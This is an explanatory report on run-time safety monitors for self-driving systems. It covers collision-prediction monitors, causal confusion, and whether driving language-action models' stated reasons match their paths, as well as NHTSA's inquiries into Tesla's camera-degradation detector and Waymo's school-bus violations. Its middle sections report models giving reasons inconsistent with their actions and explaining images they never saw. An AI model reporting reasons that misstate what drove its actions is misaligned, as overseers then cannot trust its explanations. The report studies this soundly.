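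SelfOracle beat EvoEye on one measure. If a single flagged frame counts as a warning, SelfOracle predicted 97.3 per cent of the highway collisions and EvoEye's monitor, before the search, 81.3 per cent. But the test data contain about 59 unsafe frames for each collision, so a monitor that flagged 5 per cent of frames at random would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of flagging at least one of them. When Cheng and colleagues required ten flagged frames in a row, SelfOracle's result fell to 12.0 per cent and EvoEye's to 34.7 per cent.

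With three consecutive frames, EvoEye warned an average of 2.3 seconds before a highway collision and 2.5 seconds before one at the junction. SelfOracle and time to collision gave 1.1 to 1.7 seconds of warning. A car that immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared can slow by about 36 miles an hour in 2.3 seconds, which would prevent many collisions in a city. The monitor takes about 6 milliseconds per update on an ordinary processor.

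The data also average about 20 frames a second, or 576,000 in an eight-hour day. Even at the 1 per cent target, the monitor would wrongly flag about 5,800 of them. Many of these false alarms would come in clusters, and requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove others, but there could still be far too many for automatic braking.

### Unusual inputs and confident errors

These monitors' alarms mean different things because the monitors use different proxies. SelfOracle raises an alarm when an image is unlike the training images, but a network can steer well through snow it has never seen and still make a bad mistake on a familiar street. Tesla's check for degraded cameras likewise assesses the quality of the view rather than the driving decision.

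The networks in an ensemble may also all agree on the same wrong angle. MarMot's checks can miss a network so badly broken that it always steers straight ahead. Such a network outputs an angle of zero for both the real image and the mirrored one, so the score is zero as well. Darkening the image, blurring it or adding noise doesn't change the output either, and the car leaves the road at the first bend without an alarm. MarMot can also raise a false alarm when the network steers correctly on the real image and goes wrong only on the altered one.

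EvoEye's alarm is closer to what engineers want to know, but it mostly reflects the traffic. When Cheng and colleagues gave the monitor only Apollo's detected objects or only its predictions, it did nearly as well as with all four signals, but it did much worse with only the control commands. A high score therefore mainly means that similar situations have ended in collisions, whether or not a mistake by Apollo caused them. The monitor also doesn't receive camera images, so it has no record of a car that Apollo fails to detect.

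A threshold also depends on the conditions in which engineers set it. EvoEye's false-alarm rates stayed close to their targets, but the test runs came from the same two situations as the training runs. Recent work on robots suggests how far the rates could rise in other situations. In *RESCUE* (2026), a monitor with a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent had a rate of 26.5 per cent in use. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps adjusting its threshold after deployment. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 8 and 9 per cent in most tests but rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when conditions drifted in several ways at once.

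A correct alarm is useful only if the car can act on it. *Dual Stress* (2026), a study of navigation in a physics simulator, tested this by repeating 85 runs with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and 82 of the collisions no longer happened. The study has not yet included a control that brakes at moments without an alarm, and braking hard at almost any time might also have prevented many of those collisions.

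### Alarms followed by safe driving

Researchers normally count an alarm as a false positive if the car then drives on safely, but the robot laps in *MarMot* show that such an alarm can correctly indicate a defect. The researchers recorded 30 laps of the first circuit by networks with milder faults, all of which stayed in the lane. The mirror check raised an alarm on 16 of these laps (53 per cent), but on none of the 30 normal laps of the same circuit by the healthy network. The study counts all 16 alarms as false because the robot never left the lane, but they are hard to explain except by the faults, so they were correct as evidence of a defect.

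SelfOracle raised no alarms on the laps with milder faults, which gives it a perfect score in this test. But it also raised none when worse faults made the robot leave the lane, so the lack of alarms on the safe laps did not show that the network was sound.

An alarm followed by safe driving is therefore a reason to suspect that the car succeeded by chance. But the input may have been unusual and harmless, or the fault too small to matter on any road. Engineers can investigate with replays like Foresee's, for example by moving the car slightly to one side or making the bend slightly sharper. If the car often leaves the road in these replays, the original drive was probably lucky, and if it never does, the alarm was probably false, at least for changes of that size.

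Outcome labels can do more harm when a monitor learns from them. During training, EvoEye labels every frame of a collision-free run as safe, even if Apollo missed another vehicle by a few centimetres. If the monitor gives such a run a high risk score, the search counts the score as an error and retraining lowers it. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* has a related weakness, because it adjusts its threshold only after successful runs, and some of those may have succeeded by luck. A better label for each run would be the share of slightly altered replays that end in a collision. This would give a near miss a high risk and an uneventful drive a low one, but it would require many more simulations.

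## Driving models that state their reasons

A monitor such as SelfOracle can warn that a network may soon steer the car off the road, but its alarm does not explain the network's steering. Some newer end-to-end models generate a sentence before each manoeuvre that gives a reason for it, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. Engineers could use this sentence as an observability point, and sort safe runs into the sound and unsound rows of the process-and-outcome table, if it reflects what determined the manoeuvre. It does not if the model would have driven the same way whatever sentence it generated.

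### How a network learns the wrong cause

Most end-to-end networks learn by imitation, training on recordings to predict what a human driver did. A network can predict this well by relying on something that accompanies the driver's decision without causing it. This problem is known as *causal confusion*, after a 2019 paper by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* describes two identical networks that learn from the same drives. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked and learns to brake for pedestrians.

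A network can score well on recorded driving even if it has learned the wrong rule. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. A network that brakes whenever the brake light is already on will disagree with the driver in only two of every 600 frames, where braking starts and where it ends, so it is right 99.7 per cent of the time. When the network drives the car, the light is off when a pedestrian appears, so the network doesn't brake and the light never comes on.

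More generally, a driver's last action affects both what the camera sees now and what the driver does next, so the two are correlated in any recording. Testing the network on more recordings won't expose the mistake, because they contain the same correlation. The correlation breaks only when the network's own actions replace the driver's.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also showed some of them the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. These networks needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better than the one that didn't, but played worse.

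*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these environments were simplified and that the experimenters had added the misleading cue themselves. But de Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in a realistic driving game where nobody had added one. A network that received the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, though both figures varied widely).

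They propose intervening to find out which inputs matter. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then let it drive with different subsets or consult an expert. In the dashboard example, switching the light on by hand would show that it doesn't make the driver brake. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as a hazard. One form is the "inertia problem", in which a network that knows the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Each form has needed its own fix or costly help from an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

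### Training a model to explain itself

A *vision-language-action* (VLA) model takes in camera images and text, writes text, and outputs a path for the car. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its cause, such as nudging right to avoid construction barriers. If o stands for the images and the car's recent motion, z for the reason and a for the path, the model works in two steps:

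π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular reason given the observations. The second is the probability of a particular path given the reason and the observations. Because the second factor also depends on the observations, the images can affect the path without going through the text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the part of the network that generates the path reads the stored internal results for the images and past motion as well as those for the reason.

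Nvidia used two methods to link the model's stated reason to its planned path. The first was to carefully label 700,000 video clips. Human and AI labellers chose each driving decision from a fixed list, and the cause they named had to be visible in the two seconds before the decision. In earlier datasets, labellers had often seen the whole clip, so their reasons referred to events the car could not yet have seen.

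Imitating these labels wasn't enough. At one stop sign, the model wrote that the car should accelerate after stopping, but its path ended halfway. Nvidia therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own reasons and paths and is scored on them. A language model graded each reason from 0 to 5 against the labelled one. A simple rule translated the path into basic actions, such as braking or steering left, and gave one point if they matched the behaviour described in the text and none otherwise. Another reward favoured safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's. The table shows the results for a small version of the model.

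| Training | Grade for reasons | Reason matches path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasons and matching | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Both, plus a safety reward | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When Nvidia trained its driving model with a reward only for the quality of its stated reasons, the reasons improved but matched the model's path less often. Anyone judging the model by its text alone would have thought it was becoming safer to rely on. Adding a reward for matching the path corrected this, but a match doesn't show that the reasons determined the path, because the model may be describing a path it would have taken anyway.

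Learning to give reasons seemed to help the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for a version that output only paths. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but this difference is well within the margins of error.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its path. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the reasons Alpamayo gave before and after reinforcement learning. The path often improved even when the reason stayed the same in quality or got worse, so better driving is not good evidence of better explanations.

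### Answers without a picture

A model can give a reason that sounds right even when it has no visual information. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured this with a test called DriveBench. They put driving questions to 12 vision-language models, which answer in text and are the type of model that VLA systems build on. They gave the models clear images, images with 15 kinds of damage (such as fog, water on the lens or a failed camera), and plain black images.

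One set of questions asked whether a particular road user was turning or going straight. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. People answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly when the images were clear.

| Model | Clear images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (small) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
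| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (large) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

The first three models did about as well without images as with them, because the question named the camera and gave the object's position in the picture, a clue to how the object is probably moving. The models also wrote explanations for what they had not seen. On open planning questions graded by another language model, GPT-4o scored 75.8 out of 100 with clear images and 73.2 with black ones.

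The last two rows show that not every model does this. DriveBench also tests question answering rather than driving, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. The grading weakness it found is more lasting, because a grader who reads only the text can't tell a description of the scene from a good guess.

When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, most models' accuracy fell, with GPT-4o's dropping by up to 14 percentage points. Some models now replied that they couldn't determine the answer from such an image, which is the right response for a car with a failed camera, but the benchmark counts it as wrong.

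*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found a similar shortcut in models that plan a path. When the researchers falsified the text accompanying the images, GPT-4o still described the scene correctly, but its path followed the false text. They propose that such models learn to plan from these written cues, as in causal confusion, and that the stated reasoning is a plausible by-product that does not affect the plan.

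### Rewriting the reason

A more direct test is to keep the images the same, replace the reason and see whether the path changes. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that testers can do this in Alpamayo by inserting new text and recomputing the model's internal results exactly as if the model had written that text itself. As a check, they reinsert the original reason, which reproduces the original path exactly.

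The largest such study is by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested four models on 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 from another. Any change of wording might disturb the path slightly, so they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. If D is the average distance between two paths, the effect of an edit is

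Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

The table gives Δ as a percentage of how far each model's path moved when its cameras were blacked out, which puts the effects on a common scale.

| Model | Reason deleted | Replaced with dots | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
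| AutoVLA, second dataset | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text to drive normally, but the content of the text matters much less. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the reason changes the path no more than paraphrasing it does, while substituting a reason with a different meaning changes the path considerably. The text can steer this model, but in ordinary driving it seems to add little to what the images already determine.

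The two Alpamayo models have the same structure, but the R1 version in this study was trained only by imitation, while 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning. Version 1.5 responded more consistently to the meaning of the text, which suggests that Nvidia's reinforcement learning strengthened the link between text and path.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link is weak in all four models, because even the strongest change of meaning had only a fifth of the effect of blacking out the cameras. That comparison is demanding, since a sentence about a pedestrian doesn't contain the positions of the lane markings, so no path could depend on the text alone. Rewriting the decision still moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, enough to put a car partly in the next lane.

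It is also unclear how closely the path *should* follow an edited reason. One edit changes "nudge left" for a truck blocking the right side into "nudge right" for a truck blocking the left. Following the edited reason would steer the car towards the truck, which is still on the right. A model that relies on its camera images instead of the false reason will look unfaithful in this test, even though it is driving safely.

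The same study also compared the original reasons with the original paths. Whenever a model wrote that the car would move left or right, the researchers checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 cases in the first dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

This measure may be unfair to the Alpamayo models, whose decisions include brief nudges within a lane. The car may be back in the middle of the lane by the end of the path, and on a bend the end of the path mostly reflects the road. Even so, AutoVLA's results show that a model's text can agree with its path without influencing it much. AutoVLA's text is a good guide to the direction of the path, probably because both come from the same images, but changing the text's meaning hardly alters the path.

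### Removing or adding an object

Engineers can also test the cited cause instead of the text, by erasing it from the images and running the model again. If the stated reason for braking is a pedestrian, for example, they erase the pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues did this for about 425 objects cited by three of the models, using an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed almost the same. The paper gives examples of such mismatches but no count.

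A stated reason can be true even if removing the object it names leaves the path unchanged. If the traffic light was also red, the car should still stop after the pedestrian is removed. Engineers would have to remove each cause separately and then both together to find out what each contributed. If the path does change, the object affected it, but not necessarily through the text.

Foutter and colleagues added hazards, such as a fire in the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 real scenes. They used Gemini, Google's AI model, to draw the hazards and then to judge whether the driving model's stated reason and path responded to them. Alpamayo-1.5's reason responded appropriately in 17 per cent of scenes and its path in 15 per cent, but the path responded for the stated reason in only 4.6 per cent. In a scene with a cyclist, the model gave yielding as its reason but steered without slowing down.

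Their own model did better, scoring 7.6 per cent on this combined measure. They trained it with a critic called Pinocchio, which checks five links: whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both the decision and the justification. On ordinary German roads, all five links held for 61 per cent of the model's outputs, compared with 43 per cent for a version trained only to match human paths, though its path error was about 4 per cent higher.

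The result for hazards is much less certain because it rests on so few scenes. The score of 7.6 per cent is five scenes out of 66, and Alpamayo-1.5's score amounts to about three. The strange look of edited images may also have lowered every model's score. Gemini supplied both the labels for training the critic and the final judgements, so the trained model may partly have learned to give answers that Gemini rates highly.

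In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify which objects matter. They sorted the objects in real scenes into those that affect the car now, those that could soon do so (a pedestrian waiting at the kerb) and those that are only visible (a parked van). They asked 13 models 7,285 questions about these objects. The best model scored 71 per cent, while Alpamayo-1.5 scored 37 per cent, below the 46 per cent expected from random answers.

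The benchmark counted unreadable replies as wrong, so a score below chance suggests problems with answer format as well as reasoning. Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's score on these questions and its path error. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. They report that conflicting reasons did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path, but they tested this on only one scene, so the larger study by Manalu and colleagues is stronger evidence.

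### Reasons as a run-time indicator

The available checks differ in what they can establish and in whether a moving car can run them.

| Check | What it can show | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the cited object from the images | Whether the object affected the path | Offline |
| Rewrite the reason | Whether the text affected the path | Mainly offline |
| Compare the reason with the planned path | Whether the car will do what the text states | On board |
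| Compare the reason with an independent object list | Whether the cited object is there, and whether the text omits an important one | On board |

None of these studies tried the last check with a separate detector, but it would work much like the comparison of camera and lidar lists. If the text mentions a pedestrian whom the lidar doesn't detect, either the model has invented one or the lidar has missed one. If the lidar detects a pedestrian in the car's path whom the text doesn't mention, the model may have missed them. An omission is harder to interpret than a false mention, because Nvidia trained its model to name only what affects the decision. The list of detected objects should come from a different sensor, since a list decoded from the same camera images could share the model's mistakes.

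Comparing the reason with the path requires fewer resources, but with current models it would raise far too many alarms to be used for automatic braking. Alpamayo-R1's reason did not match its path in 17 per cent of cases after full training. At one check per second, that rate would produce about 4,900 alarms in eight hours. Ordinary driving might produce fewer, because Nvidia's test clips all contained a decision and the rule counted uninterpretable reasons as mismatches. Offline, engineers could use the mismatches to choose which recordings to review first.

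Engineers could also compare a model's stated reasons across similar scenes. For example, when Li and colleagues added an irrelevant second vehicle, LMDrive waited instead of merging. A model that wrote its reasons might have cited the second vehicle, and engineers would know where to look. If it gave the same reason for merging and for waiting, they would know that the text left out whatever had changed the decision.

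Nvidia lists run-time safety checks among the advantages of written reasoning, and Foutter and colleagues believe that training can make the reasons more faithful. Manalu and colleagues warn that the text can make a model seem more transparent than it is, and *More Than Meets the Eye?* gives the same warning. The evidence supports using the text to find faults, but not to rule them out. A reason that contradicts the path or the scene reveals a fault, though perhaps only in the explanation, while a reason that fits both may still not be how the model chose the path. Foutter and colleagues prove a version of this for their five links, which must all hold if the reasoning is faithful but can also hold if it isn't.

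Developers also have practical motives for dropping the written reasons. Writing the reason takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needs for each decision. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning can make planning worse in some scenarios. Its model reasons instead in hidden vectors trained to capture the geometry and motion of the scene. Engineers may be able to decode some of that information, but they would have no written reason to check.

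## Tesla's detection of degraded cameras

Tesla's cars have a run-time indicator that is supposed to detect when sun, fog or dust degrades their cameras' view, and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether it fails to do this in time.

The warning from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is meant for a human because FSD leaves the driver responsible and is therefore not an ADS. NHTSA records that Tesla classes FSD as Level 2, or partial automation, which needs a fully attentive driver. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of the owner's manual, repeats this requirement and warns that direct sun, fog, rain and snow can significantly degrade performance. According to Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, the car displays a message if a camera is obstructed or blinded, and the self-driving features may become unavailable.

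Tesla's system does sometimes warn the driver about a degraded camera. Futurism describes a photograph that the investor Ross Gerber took while driving towards the sun, in which the screen displays "Take Over Immediately" and a message that the front camera is blocked or blinded. NHTSA is concerned about drives in which the warning came too late or not at all.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

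NHTSA began its evaluation with four crashes, listed in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In each, a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. NHTSA examined whether FSD responded properly to poor visibility, and the evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Transport Topics, this step could provide the basis for a recall. By then NHTSA had narrowed the alleged defect to the degradation detector. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents still to be analysed.

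Tesla introduced the detector in 2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

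Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars give no usable crash rate, because many owners may seldom use FSD and nobody outside Tesla knows how far they drive with it in fog or glare. The count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes, according to NHTSA's closing summary of the earlier evaluation. None of the nine came from a consumer complaint, according to NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). A driver who gets no warning and hits nothing may never learn that the cameras were blinded, so complaints are unlikely to reveal successes by chance.

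### Tesla's position

Tesla told NHTSA that the updated detector, had it been installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and the update apparently would not have changed the other six.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw readings rather than a processed picture, which could preserve detail in very bright areas. This method could not recover light that fog or dust had scattered before it reached the lens. In Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called "a pure AI solution with cameras" the right choice and contrasted it with Waymo's expensive sensors.

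Tesla's public statements have been less cautious than its manual. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA quotes 15 examples and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Musk answered a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight with "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed either statement would have less reason to take over when the view deteriorated.

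### What NHTSA asked for

The information request, dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 questions. It excludes conditions that the car can clear itself, for example with wipers, headlights or a change of camera exposure. The questions about the detector in effect list the information an outsider would need to judge it.

| Subject | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Timing | The intervals from when an obstruction comes into view to its recognition, the alert and any disengagement |
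| Range | How far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| Accuracy | Correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detector, with their thresholds |
| Training | How many of the detector's images show fog, glare or airborne dust |
| Known gaps | Which conditions the system cannot recognise |
| Trade-offs | Changes since April 2023 that reduced needless braking, and their effect on misses |
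| Radar | All material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" |

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has also asked why, and whether Tesla studied how the changes affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene.

A rough calculation shows how much the chime could matter. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 miles an hour (29 metres per second) and dust hides a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 60 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 90 metres, or 3.1 seconds. The detector has 1.6 seconds to recognise the dust if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a chime, but only 0.1 seconds if the driver is looking elsewhere and takes 3 seconds to notice and react to a silent yellow message.

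Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, and a detector tuned to catch every patch of glare would probably trigger one often. But a quieter warning needs earlier detection to compensate, and NHTSA's findings suggest that Tesla's system was already detecting camera degradation late.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, with penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight answers to 23 September, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and the attempts to reduce needless braking. The answer about the colour and the chime was still due in August. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese financial site, still described the investigation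 as open on 5 December 2026, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation by then.

### An empty road or a hidden one

NHTSA's documents don't explain why such a detector is hard to build. The explanation below is inferred from how cameras work, and its figures are invented.

A camera-only system has to estimate the quality of its view from the same images that it uses to drive, and an empty object list may mean an empty road or a hidden vehicle. Suppose there is a vehicle within 100 metres ahead 30 per cent of the time, and the software misses a share m of these vehicles but never reports one that isn't there. When the list is empty, the probability that a vehicle is there anyway is

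P = 0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7)

P is about 0.4 per cent in clear air, where m is 1 per cent, and about 20 per cent in glare, where m is 60 per cent. The degradation detector is supposed to indicate which of these conditions the car is in, without any information about whether the vehicle exists.

Low contrast or a patch of saturated white pixels can indicate that a camera's view is degraded. But an average over the whole image may hardly change when a low sun blots out only the small area containing the vehicle ahead.

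Fog creates a similar problem with distance. In a standard model, the contrast of an object at distance x falls to

C(x) = C₀ · e^(−3x/V)

where C₀ is its contrast close up and V is the visibility, here the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, an object 10 metres away keeps 74 per cent of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 22 per cent. At 65 miles an hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 104 metres to stop. The nearby road, which fills much of the picture, can therefore look fairly clear while a vehicle at the distance that matters has almost disappeared.

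Checking the object list over time, as in the Apollo experiments, could help when FSD loses track of a vehicle but not when it never detected one. Monitors like SelfOracle wouldn't solve the problem either, because Tesla's fleet has probably recorded so much glare from low sun that these monitors wouldn't flag it as unfamiliar.

### Radar as a reference

A second kind of sensor that glare, fog and dust hardly affect, such as the radar in the experiments on comparing modules, would give the car more evidence. Suppose a radar misses 5 per cent of vehicles whatever the light, reports a vehicle on 2 per cent of empty roads, and makes errors independently of the camera. In the glare example, if the camera's list is empty but the radar reports a vehicle, the probability that one is there rises from 20 to 92 per cent. If the radar reports nothing either, the probability falls to about 1 per cent.

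The check on image quality would still be needed with radar. On a foggy road with no traffic, the camera and radar lists of detected vehicles are both empty, so comparing them raises no alarm until the camera misses a vehicle. By then, the driver may have little time to react. A quality check can in principle warn the driver as the fog thickens.

According to 试驾备忘录, Musk objects that contradictory data from several sensors confuse the system and create more risk than a single sensor does. This is a serious argument against letting radar influence the steering, but a much weaker one against using radar only as a reference. A small group of test cars could record radar data without passing it to FSD. Engineers could later check how often the radar tracked a vehicle that the cameras missed, and whether the detector raised an alarm.

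### Testing the detector without waiting for crashes

A large fleet could also test the detector using only cameras, by checking earlier images against later ones. This proposal is an inference too, and none of NHTSA's documents describes it or shows whether Tesla already does something similar.

A car driving into the sun may first detect a parked lorry at 40 metres. Because the lorry was parked, engineers can use the car's recorded motion to work out where the lorry should have appeared in earlier images, at 60, 80 and 100 metres. If FSD normally detects a parked lorry at 120 metres in clear air, this detection was late, and engineers can check whether the degradation alarm was on between 120 and 40 metres. Moving vehicles are harder to check, because engineers would have to estimate the vehicles' earlier positions from their speed after detection.

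With invented results for 100,000 vehicles approached in low sun, the comparison might look like this.

| | Detected late | Detected at the usual distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm on** | 300 | 1,980 |
| **Alarm off** | 700 | 97,020 |

The detector would have caught 30 per cent of the late detections and raised a false alarm for 2 per cent of the other vehicles. Only 13 per cent of its alarms would have coincided with a late detection. Engineers could calculate the same figures for each software version and see whether a change that reduced false alarms had also increased misses.

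The numbers would also be far more precise than the crash figures. With 1,000 late detections, the 30 per cent would be accurate to within about three percentage points, whereas Tesla's three crashes out of nine are compatible with an update that affects about 12 to 65 per cent of such crashes. Interventions are also rare. Discussing robotaxi tests in Austin on the 2025 earnings call, a Tesla executive said "you can go many days without getting any single intervention", which makes it hard to tell whether the software is improving. Late detections should be much more common than interventions.

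The method is biased in the detector's favour because it counts only objects that the cameras eventually detected. A vehicle that turned off while still hidden by the glare is left out. Other cars could fill some of these gaps. For example, a car passing in the opposite direction, with the sun behind it, may get a clear view of the same parked lorry a minute later. Engineers would also have to exclude objects that appeared late because a bend or another vehicle had hidden them.

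### Blacked-out crash reports

Outsiders can't run any of these checks on Tesla's cars, and they often can't read what happened in a crash. A standing order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold confidential business information.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025 and were hit by other vehicles. Both drivers died. The public reports confirm that a driver assistance system was engaged. Tesla had the narrative, the software version and the field for the system's operating area redacted, so readers can't tell whether poor visibility, or a false alarm about it, contributed to either stop. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026)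 raised the same concern about redacted records.

The visibility investigation has similar gaps. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's answers has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which concerns data on eight reported incidents, Tesla argues that publication would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing how its software works, what data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents.

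NHTSA can still read the redacted material, but it depends on Tesla to collect and report it. In August 2025, the agency opened a separate inquiry into late crash reports (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection that it had since fixed. The public has much less detail about Tesla's nine crashes than about Uber's crash in Tempe. The NTSB published a second-by-second account of what Uber's software had detected and predicted, whereas the public summaries of Tesla's crashes don't give the time between each alert and the impact.

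Tesla has since released some narratives. According to ArenaEV, older robotaxi reports that the company unredacted describe two collisions in which a remote operator drove the car, once into a metal fence and once into a construction barricade.

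## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses without hitting anybody. An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped until the signals end. A car that passes the bus before then breaks the law even if no child is in the road, so an outsider can see the failure even though it never appears in collision statistics.

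### From a video in Atlanta to a recall query

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (Korosec, 2025) reported Waymo's explanation that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

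The news from Atlanta led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own recordings. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, a district police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the cameras had recorded 12 violations by October, and on 29 October the district wrote to Waymo to demand a fix and $2,100 in unpaid fines (NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*).

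Waymo gives its own chronology in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event, also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on. In October, engineers analysing a rise in the rate of such events found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of its normal release schedule, and installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

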